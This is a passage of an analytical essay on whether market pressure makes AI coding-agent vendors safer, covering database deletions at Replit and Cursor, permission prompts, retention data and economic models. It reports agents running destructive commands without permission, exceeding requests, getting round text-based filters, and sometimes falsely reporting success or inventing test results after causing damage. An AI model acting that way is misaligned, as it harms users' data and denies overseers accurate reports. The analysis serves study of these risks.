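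Better-judged asking is still possible. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a method that works in four steps:

1. The agent lists what the user might want and estimates the probability of each possibility.
2. It works out how good its best action would be if it acted now.
3. For each question it could ask, it imagines the likely answers and estimates how much better its action would be after hearing them.
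4. It subtracts the cost of bothering the user, and asks the best question only if something is left over.

Dong and colleagues tested a more detailed version of calibrated asking that makes the agent more willing to ask when the stakes are high. They tried it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test that mixed animal guessing with higher-stakes medical diagnosis, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rule based on confidence alone. None of these tasks involved destroying data, and the method still relies on the model's own probability estimates. If the model thinks a disk almost certainly holds no live data, the agent won't ask.

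*CONTRA* (2026) addresses the same problem in programming. It reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss questions they need to ask. Its method searches broadly for possible questions, then drops those that don't matter. Using the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code or OpenHands, and struck a better balance between missed and needless ones. The method also exists as a Claude Code plugin, so a vendor could plausibly offer something similar. But the questions are about how a program should behave, and asking better ones wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from deleting a disk.

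An agent can also avoid a question by looking for the answer itself, so better judgment can mean fewer questions as well as better ones. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if they do. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After three failures, the next has about a 17% chance, so asking becomes more attractive.

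Another advantage of containment is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Replit's separate databases and Railway's delayed deletions probably gave customers much less reason to leave over that kind of loss, without making agents ask more often. Containment can annoy customers too, as it did at Replit, but a restriction that users rarely notice should drive away fewer of them than a prompt they see all day.

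Besides containment, reversibility and automatic checks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest automatically stopping operations that pass a safety limit, and using systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person. Well-judged asking is only one of several options they list, so their argument about business sense supports better control of agents much more strongly than it supports asking.

Asking also requires a user who can respond usefully. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on research in a computational biology laboratory, argues that putting a person in the loop provides oversight only if the builders design workable ways to exercise it. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, users need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing and be able to control it before they can intervene meaningfully. A vendor that wants good answers may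 therefore have to build better displays and controls as well as write better questions, which would make asking more expensive than the prompts alone.

Backups and sandboxes can't always replace asking the user. A backup doesn't show which of two reasonable designs the user prefers, and a sandbox can't take back an email or a payment to a stranger. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends limiting agents to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer, and requiring explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. In its example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should refer its first four-figure refund to a person. A vendor can enforce this with a fixed rule, so the agent doesn't have to predict its own errors, and small refunds go through without interrupting anyone.

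## Whether customers leave after an agent fails

Jason Lemkin was still using Replit about a week after its agent deleted his database, and was praising its "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). He told Fortune that vibe-coded apps weren't yet ready for many commercial uses and that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim that his data was gone. He later wrote on his own site, SaaStr, that he had built more than ten production apps in 125 days and that people had used them over 750,000 times. By his 2026 conference, which Replit's chief executive attended, his company had three human staff and more than 21 agents, according to SaaStr (2026).

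Lemkin is a poor guide to what other customers do. He got his records back, and his large following gave Replit a good reason to look after him. A customer who lost a database for good and had no audience might have cancelled. Still, Lemkin kept using Replit even as he hurt it with bad publicity, so complaints alone don't show that a vendor is losing business.

Jer Crane of PocketOS went on discussing improvements with Railway, but whether he kept paying Railway or Cursor is not established.

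### Revenue at Replit and Cursor

Replit's revenue rose about fivefold over ten months, starting around the time of the deletion. The table gives annualised revenue, roughly the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The September figure comes from Replit (2025). The others are estimates by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. They appear in Sacra's *Replit at $106M ARR* and two later updates, *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* (Asplund) and *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026).

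| Date | Replit's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $16 million |
| June 2025, the month before the deletion | $106 million |
| September 2025 | $150 million |
| October 2025 | $253 million |
| End of 2025 | $300 million |
| April 2026 | $525 million |

Investors weren't put off either. Replit was already raising money at a $3 billion valuation that summer, according to Sacra, and it closed the round at that valuation in September. Its previous valuation, from 2023, was $1.16 billion (Bort, 2025, *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*). In March 2026 it raised another $400 million at a $9 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation*).

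Replit could have lost customers over the failure and still grown. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 paying customers, gains 20,000 a month and normally loses 4,000, so it ends the month with 116,000. If a notorious failure doubles the cancellations to 8,000, it still ends the month with 112,000, which is 12% growth. Replit's growth did slow, from about 37% a month in the first half of 2025 to about 24% a month between June and October, but it would probably have slowed anyway after revenue had grown more than sixfold.

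User counts are even less informative. Sacra reports more than 40 million Replit users in September 2025 and more than 50 million the following March, but only about 175,000 customers were paying in mid-2025. Someone who gives up on the agent may well leave a free account open. Part of Replit's revenue depends on how much customers use the agent, so revenue can rise while the number of customers falls.

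The only retention figure found has the same problem. *Replit Stays Independent with 300% NRR and Secure AI Coding* reports net revenue retention of up to 300% and credits low cancellations. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. If ten customers each paid $100, four left, and the other six now pay $500 each, the group's payments have risen from $1,000 to $3,000, which is 300% retention even though 40% of the customers left.

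Lovable is a better comparison because it also sells an agent to people who can't program but has had no famous deletion. Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $100 million in July 2025, and Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reports $500 million in June 2026. That is growth of about 16% a month, compared with about 17% for Replit from June 2025 to April 2026. If the deletion had driven away a large share of Replit's customers, Replit should have grown more slowly than Lovable. The comparison would miss a small loss, though, or any damage to both companies, such as people deciding that vibe coding in general was unsafe.

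It is harder to tell from Cursor's figures whether customers left. On 16 June 2026, less than eight weeks after Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's data, SpaceX signed a binding deal to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). But the acquisition process had begun in April, according to Cursor (2026), whose announcement emphasised access to computing power for training models. Cursor's sales are now part of SpaceX's AI revenue, which also includes computing leases and the Grok models. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, puts that revenue at $7.6 billion for the third quarter.

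Ramp, which processes companies' spending, has data closer to what a proper test would need. Ramp (2026) finds that 95% of organisations buying from its category of AI coding tools use Cursor, down one percentage point from a year earlier. A year is far too long a period to isolate the effect of one weekend in April, and a company that moves most of its work elsewhere but keeps a few Cursor subscriptions still counts as a user. The market was also growing quickly. Cognition, which sells a rival coding agent called Devin, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in September (Cognition, 2026).

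Around 4% of businesses cancel OpenAI each month, and a similar share cancel Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. A good test of whether failures drive customers away would track that rate for a vendor whose agent failed and for its rivals, for several months before and after the failure. It would track spending too, because 79% of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI and can move work from one to the other without cancelling. Ideally, it would compare customers who lost data with similar customers of the same vendor who didn't. Vendors could make this comparison using their own records, but none is known to have published one.

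### What developers do after smaller failures

Developers can distrust AI tools and still use them more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% the year before, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output and only 33% trusted it. Lemkin's loss came shortly after the survey closed, so it can't explain the distrust. A developer who distrusts the output can check it more carefully and keep the subscription, in which case the vendor loses no revenue.

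Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at behaviour instead of opinions. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded by developers who had made their logs public. Some worked in code editors such as Cursor and others in command-line agents, mainly Claude Code. The analysis had three steps:

1. A language model read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.
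2. A second pass threw out claims that the conversation didn't support. This removed nearly half of them and left 16,118.
3. The model classified each remaining episode by what went wrong, why, how much damage it did, and who put it right.

Two human reviewers judged that 93% of a sample of 200 episodes were genuine.

The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. Some of these agents ran destructive commands without permission. Others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, so users complain about agents asking too often as well as too rarely. In another 10% of episodes, the agent went beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

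Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 8.4% of episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes (0.07%). In one of those 11, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, so the exact count is uncertain, but such damage is clearly rare in these logs.

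Developers usually responded to a failure by telling the agent to fix it. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, since people seldom type that a problem has gone away. In about 1,376 of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in about 83, and the agent noticed its own mistake in about 45. Developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

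Many developers kept using the agent despite repeated trouble. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Part of that gap presumably reflects difficult projects, which cause trouble repeatedly. The figures also don't measure how many people gave up, because a developer who abandons the agent produces no next session. Developers who publish their logs are probably keener on agents than most, so they may be slower to leave.

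### Learning from losses that rarely happen

Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. If every developer faced that rate, about 90% would get through their first 200 sessions without one and could conclude from experience that the agent never destroys anything.

Psychologists have studied how people choose in this position. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave 100 people choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what outcomes each gave, then made a choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

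Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically pressed about fifteen times, or seven or eight per button. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the big loss. Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones, which suggests that a person who has just lost data will be very careful for a while and then relax.

Yechiam, Erev and Barron applied the idea to safety devices in a 2006 paper in *Safety Science*. They studied car radios with a front panel that drivers can remove to deter thieves. Owners removed the panel less often as they gained experience. Removing it is a small nuisance on every trip, while theft is rare, so after most trips the effort seems wasted.

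A permission prompt follows the same pattern. It interrupts the user every time and very occasionally prevents a disaster. The research therefore predicts that people will start with prompts on and switch them off as harmless sessions accumulate, even if the prompts are worth having. The popularity of bypass mode fits this prediction, as does Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. New Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

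But the same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Some had evidently moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is different from forgetting the risk. Testers caught few dangerous commands at a prompt, so switching the prompts off may also be a sensible response to a safeguard that, unlike removing the radio panel, often fails even when people use it.

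The experiments suggest that famous failures make customers more wary of agents, while private experience makes them less so. A newcomer who reads about PocketOS is in a similar position to the people who read the odds, and a vivid story may make the danger seem larger than it is. An existing customer can weigh the story against hundreds of uneventful sessions. Bad publicity should therefore put off new buyers more than it drives away current ones, and a vendor that looked only at cancellations would underestimate the harm.

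### CrowdStrike, Tylenol and recalled toys

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. Customers knew that CrowdStrike was to blame.

Hardly any CrowdStrike customers left after its outage. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported gross retention of over 97%, less than half a percentage point lower than the quarter before. Gross retention is the share of existing subscription revenue that a company keeps after cancellations. It excludes extra purchases, so growth can't mask departures as it could in Replit's 300% figure. Long contracts will have delayed some departures, but gross retention was still about 97% a year after the outage. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products and more flexible terms to keep them,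 so part of the outage's cost to the company came through discounts.

CrowdStrike still changed its update process. The faulty file was a type of update the company had been sending to all customers at once. Afterwards it tested these files more thoroughly, released them in stages so that a bad one would reach a small group first, and let customers decide when their machines would receive them. The staged release is a form of containment. Letting customers choose the timing is closer to asking permission, though they can choose once in their settings instead of answering a prompt for every update.

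A vendor may become more careful even when few customers leave. CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue was about $4 billion, so losing half a percent of it would mean losing about $20 million a year, and the company had far more to lose if a second outage followed. Delta Air Lines also sued CrowdStrike, and a committee of the US Congress questioned one of its executives. The effect of the fear of losing customers can't be separated from the effects of the lawsuits and the embarrassment. The low number of departures doesn't refute the claim that users punish errors, since customers may have stayed because the vendor fixed the fault. Lemkin's praise for Replit's improvements suggests he stayed for that reason.

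Customers leave much faster when switching is easy. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area, and seven people died. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from about 37% to 7%, then recovered to about 30% within a year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Shoppers could pick up another brand from the same shelf, while a company that replaces CrowdStrike has to install new security software on every machine.

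Coding agents probably fall between Tylenol and CrowdStrike. Many businesses already pay for more than one agent, which makes switching easier than replacing CrowdStrike, but a customer whose app runs on Replit would have to move its code, hosting and database. A painkiller that might be poisoned is also much more frightening than an agent that might delete files, so the speed at which Tylenol lost market share is a rough upper limit on how quickly customers might leave.

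Recalls can also hurt manufacturers that recalled nothing. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found this in their study of the American toy recalls of 2007, many of them over lead paint, and Klein and Leffler's theory would predict it. If the deleted database had the same effect, it would have hurt Lovable as well as Replit, and comparing their growth would have hidden the damage.

### Who punished Cruise

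Self-driving taxis are a common example of caution paying off, and Waymo and Cruise seem to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the safer companies have done better. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded slowly, while Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, expanded fast and no longer runs taxis. The case supports the argument about users only if Cruise failed because passengers stopped using it.

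The order of events suggests otherwise:

1. In August 2023, a California commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet.
2. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.
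3. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging.
4. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.
5. In December 2024 General Motors stopped paying for the taxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand and growing competition.

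Passengers had only about three weeks to abandon Cruise between the accident and the suspension, and for most of that time the public didn't know about the dragging. The regulator then took Cruise's taxis off the road, and General Motors, which owned Cruise and had already spent more than $10 billion on it, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Expected customer demand may have influenced that decision, since Waymo had spent the intervening year winning passengers in San Francisco. But Waymo faced little competition that year, mostly because the state had suspended Cruise.

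Caution helped Waymo, which kept its permits and went on carrying passengers. But Waymo also had a very rich parent and possibly better technology, so we can't tell from two companies how much of its success came from being careful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that safety has slowed the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences, citing self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. They add that regulation often enforces these limits. On that reading, Cruise illustrates their broader view well but is a weak example of market forces acting alone.

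No regulator took Replit or Cursor off the market after their agents deleted live databases. Both could keep selling while they decided what to change, and customers had to judge for themselves whether the products were safe enough to keep using.

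## Why vendors may cut the safety that buyers cannot see

Customers are poorly placed to make that judgment. A programmer who tries two agents for an afternoon will know which is faster and which interrupts more, but not which is likelier to delete a database next spring. The argument that vendors will cut hidden safety starts from this difference:

1. Buyers notice an agent's speed and its interruptions almost at once.
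2. They can't see the risk of a rare disaster, so two agents that differ only in that risk look the same to them.
3. They therefore won't pay more for the safer one.
4. Lowering the risk costs the vendor money, or makes the agent slower or more annoying.
5. A vendor that lowers the risk anyway loses profit or customers to vendors that don't.
6. Other vendors see this and cut back too. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because rivals that cut it gain sales or speed.

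Step 4 doesn't hold for every safeguard. Railway built its two-day delay on deletions within days, and the delay interrupts nobody, so the company has little reason to remove it whether or not buyers know about it. The argument applies to safeguards that are expensive or get in users' way, such as the stricter filtering that Anthropic gave up so that its classifier would wrongly block fewer ordinary actions. Users notice when an ordinary action is blocked but rarely see when the classifier lets through one it should have stopped, so a vendor that cared only about sales would also have loosened the filter.

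### A market where sellers know more than buyers

The best-known account of how hidden quality affects a market is about used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, assumed that sellers know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average. With his units turned into thousands of dollars, his example goes like this:

1. Cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely. Each is worth half as much again to a buyer, so both sides could gain from a sale.
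2. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 to their owners on average, and $750 to buyers.
3. Buyers won't pay $1,000 for something worth $750 on average.
4. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average value to buyers drops to about $563. The same happens at every lower price, so nobody sells a car.

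Sales of agents have grown very quickly instead of collapsing like this. Even a careless agent is worth more to many customers than it costs, so they buy it without being able to judge its safety. Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's model, vendors can also improve what they sell.

His other conclusion carries over better. He argued that when buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. Suppose a careless agent destroys data in 1 session in 10,000 and a careful one in 1 in 100,000, and each loss costs the user $5,000. Someone with 500 sessions a year can expect to lose $250 with the careless agent and $25 with the careful one, so the careful agent is worth $225 a year more. But if half the vendors are careful and buyers can't tell which half, they will pay only $112.50 a year more for any agent than for one they knew was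 careless, and the careless vendors collect that premium too.

Akerlof pointed to guarantees as one remedy, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller. If vendors promised to pay customers $5,000 for every database their agents destroyed, the promise would cost the careless vendor $250 per customer per year and the careful one $25. The careful vendor could then charge less, and buyers could choose the safer agent by price. But a customer with a guarantee has less reason to keep backups, and the vendor would argue that the customer had approved the command.

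*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes vendors that have begun promising to cover certain customer losses and start-ups that have begun insuring businesses against small and medium AI accidents. Insurers have a financial reason to check how safe a product is, so their willingness to cover it gives buyers some information about its safety. Trout works for one of these start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but concludes that it is too early to tell whether such policies make vendors more careful.

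### What users can learn from experience

Economists also classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which people inspect before buying, and wine, which they judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

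Users can judge an agent's speed by using it. For a single user, its risk of destroying data is closer to a credence quality, which buyers can't judge even after use, although a loss may be obvious when it happens. Over a year of 500 sessions, a user has about a 5% chance of seeing the careless agent destroy data, compared with about 0.5% for the careful one. So about 95% of the careless vendor's users notice no difference that year.

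A year without a loss should barely change a buyer's view of an agent. A buyer who starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be careless or careful should still put the chance that it is careless at 49% after a year of 500 sessions without a loss. A year with a loss should raise that to about 91%, but by then the buyer has already lost the data.

The difference becomes obvious to anyone who can count across many users:

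| Who is counting | Sessions a year | Losses expected with the careless agent | Losses expected with the careful agent | Chance that the careless agent causes no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 500 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 95% |
| A company with 100 users | 50,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Everyone, if there are 100,000 users | 50 million | 5,000 | 500 | Practically zero |

The careless vendor's customers suffer 4,500 more losses a year, but most of them have never met. If they all complained, the vendor would hear of nearly 14 losses a day and could see the pattern. Outsiders could count the cases only with a public register or persistent press coverage.

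These failure rates are invented, and the true ones may be higher. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in about 1 session in 1,870. At that rate, a user who runs 500 sessions a year would have about a 23% chance of suffering such damage that year, which is easier to notice. But their count includes the loss of unsaved work, and a deleted production database is presumably much rarer.

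### Whether large customers can tell

A serious objection to the idea that buyers can't see the risk is that a company with 100 users can learn about it from experience, even if an individual can't. The middle row of the table shows that such a company would almost certainly lose data at least once a year with the careless agent, and would be very unlikely to lose data five times in one year with the careful one. It may also employ people who can investigate each loss, and many businesses already pay for two agents and could compare them.

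The company has less time to learn than the table implies, because vendors keep replacing the models inside their agents. If a new model arrives every three months, the company has only 12,500 sessions in which to judge each one. It should expect 1.25 losses from the careless agent in that time, and has about a 29% chance of seeing none. The count also depends on the company's own habits, since a team that gives its agent the password to a live database will lose more data with either product.

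Trout is doubtful about expert buyers for a different reason. A business that uses AI in many parts of its work may not be able to foresee the consequences, and commentators argue that these systems are so complex and change so quickly that assessing them fully is extremely difficult. That seems right for the full range of possible failures, but counting lost databases is much easier.

A long business relationship also gives a vendor more reason to invest in safety, because the customer has more time to discover how the vendor behaves and the vendor has more future sales to lose. Askell and colleagues list long-term dealings among their conditions for markets to reward safety. Another of their conditions is that the company has accurate information about how safe its product is. A vendor that overestimates its agent's safety will spend too little on improving it, even if its customers are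 well informed and loyal.

This last condition may be getting harder to meet. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Long relationships also matter less to a vendor that may not survive for long. Trout argues that loss-making AI start-ups are under pressure to grow quickly or lose their investors, and that they probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare accident.

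### Damage that the agent doesn't mention

The figures so far assume that people know when they have lost something, but their agents often don't tell them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and in another 49 somebody had demonstrated a way to attack the agent. The researchers analysed the impact of these 207 cases.

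In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21%, it acknowledged the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Users usually noticed the harm. In cases where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed it immediately and 10% later. In the other 8%, mostly silent thefts of passwords and similar secrets, the victim never found out and a security researcher reported the case. This is a problem for the argument about hidden safety, because lost data is much easier to notice than many other harms from AI.

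The 83% is probably too high, though, since people who haven't noticed a loss don't report it. Whether they notice depends partly on the type of damage. Deletions made up 39% of the cases, while 44% involved overwriting or altering files, sometimes by replacing working code with a placeholder. The remaining 17% were leaks. A company will notice within hours that its customer table is gone, but it may never connect a stolen password with the agent that leaked it. There is therefore more reason to expect vendors to neglect protection against leaks and quiet corruption than against deleted databases.

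Customers who notice a loss also can't always undo it. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, some or all of the loss was permanent. Even a customer who notices a loss immediately had no way of knowing the risk when choosing the agent.

Reading the technical details wouldn't have helped that customer much. Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in rules that agents use to filter dangerous commands. Claude Code had about 150, which Anthropic doesn't publish, Codex had 120, and OpenCode had ten. Cursor had none, although it ran commands in a sandbox by default. The number of rules is a poor guide to how much data an agent will destroy, because the rules check the text of a command, not its effect. An agent that can't use the ordinary delete command can remove the same file with a line of Python.

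Permission prompts have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues describe a programmer whose agent asks to build a project that contains a malicious component. The prompt shows a routine build command, but running it secretly reads the programmer's login key. Even a user who reads every prompt carefully would probably approve it.

Vendors could make more of this safety visible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows the agent what each command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the usual setup and needed less of the user's attention. Buyers would notice both the list of changes and the shorter wait, so vendors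 would have a commercial reason to offer something similar. But YoloFS protects files on the user's machine, so it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database on Railway.

### What vendors disclose

A buyer who can't judge safety from experience might look for the vendor's test results. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for such results when they compiled *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents and corrections from the vendors. They left out products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but included Claude Code and Codex because people can use them for other work.

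The AI Agent Index found no results from the vendor's own safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Across the eight kinds of safety information it covers for each agent, 135 of 240 items were missing. Its *Further Details* adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Vendors more often test the underlying model, but those tests reveal little about the permissions, tools and filters that vendors build around it.

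Staufer and colleagues contrast this silence with what vendors publish about their agents' abilities. The contrast is fairly small, since nine agents came with scores on tests of ability and five with internal safety results. Most vendors published neither. A vendor may have run tests without publishing the results. Only four companies gave substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked them to check the entries, so the count probably misses some unpublished work.

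Agents for business workflows disclosed the least, even though expert buyers might be expected to demand more information. These agents lacked 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Vendors of workflow agents tend to offer certificates of data security instead. HubSpot, for example, states that an outside firm tested the security of its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. Large customers may get more detail privately before signing a contract. Smaller ones presumably have to rely on the certificate, which doesn't show how often the agent makes a destructive mistake.

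In theory, vendors should publish their safety results voluntarily, but only if buyers can compare the figures and assume that a vendor that stays silent is less safe. The safest vendor then gains by publishing. Buyers assume that the others are worse, which gives the second safest a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive ones, but buyers can't use these figures to choose between Claude Code and Codex because the tests measured different things.

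Even so, the best-known companies published the most safety information. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory that sellers with valuable future sales have more reason to protect their reputations. It also means buyers have the least safety information about lesser-known products.

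### How measurement shifts a vendor's effort

Vendors may neglect safety that buyers cannot see, even when nobody decides to. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and a bonus would make people work harder. One reason is that most jobs include several tasks, and only some are easy to measure. A bonus for exam results encourages a teacher to drill pupils for the exam and spend less time on everything else.

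An agent vendor's staff face a similar choice if managers judge them by sales, cancellations and the length of uninterrupted sessions. Moving an engineer from preventing rare deletions to removing prompts that interrupt sessions will make uninterrupted sessions longer within weeks, while the extra deletions may not affect any of the three measures noticeably. In the earlier example with a thousand customers, 20 extra failures a month led to only one departure, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary cancellations.

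Vendors don't publish how they set their employees' targets, so this is an inference from the theory. The figures they do publish give it some support. Cursor reported how often its Auto-review blocks an action and how many chats it interrupts, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

The same tendency can improve safety once a vendor starts measuring it, as OpenAI did when it scored its models on preserving users' edits. But the models may have improved less at avoiding kinds of destruction that nobody scored.

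### Racing when there are no buyers

Firms can also cut safety for reasons other than hidden quality. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has no customers. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

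Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, three things matter:

1. Its chance of finishing first rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Finishing first, instead of letting a rival do so, is worth *s* × *e*. Here *e* is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster.

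Teams keep cutting until the gain, *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*. This gives

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Both teams in the first case would be better off if neither had cut anything. Each would still win half the time, but the winner's AI would always succeed.

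If the two teams in this race know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. This doesn't contradict Akerlof, who was concerned with what buyers know about quality, not what competitors know about each other's progress.

Agent vendors differ from these teams in two ways, which have opposite effects on caution. In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, yet the teams still cut safety. A vendor whose agent deletes a database keeps nearly all its customers, so it has less reason to be careful than they do. But the model has only one winner, while several vendors can sell agents at the same time, so a vendor loses much less by coming second and has less reason to cut safety.

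Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies and concede that it depends on the value of being first. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and studies of other industries suggest that this often outweighs the leader's advantage. For coding agents, the advantage of being first may be modest, since many businesses already pay for two agents and can move work between them. Vendors still have to keep up with each other, though, and this ongoing competition also rewards speed.

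Races of this kind are rare in many other industries, even where speed matters. A drug company gains a lot by reaching the market before its rivals, but it can't skip the safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, industry standards, legal liability and market pressure together make established companies bear more of the cost of their failures, including some of the harm to outsiders. These pressures set a minimum level of safety that competition can't easily push firms below, so they can prevent a race to the bottom even when buyers can't tell how safe a product is.

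Trout also expects competition to work reasonably well for frequent failures that cost customers money, because fixing them improves the product. He worries more about rare catastrophes, meaning losses above roughly $100 million. A deleted database costs far less than that, and such losses can be frequent, since the careless vendor in the earlier example would cause 5,000 a year. By his reasoning, vendors should eventually deal with ordinary data loss, as Replit and Railway partly did, and are more likely to neglect a kind of accident that has not yet happened.

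### When rivals share a reputation

A failure can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, as the toy recalls of 2007 did. According to Trout, when firms share a reputation, a careless firm can benefit from its rivals' good name, and the rivals share the damage when something goes wrong.

Suppose a notorious deletion by one vendor's agent would cost the industry $100 million in sales, spread across vendors in proportion to their size. If the vendor responsible had a tenth of the market, it would lose $10 million. It wouldn't spend $20 million to prevent the accident, even though that would save the industry $100 million. It would spend the money if customers blamed only the vendor responsible and it bore the whole loss.

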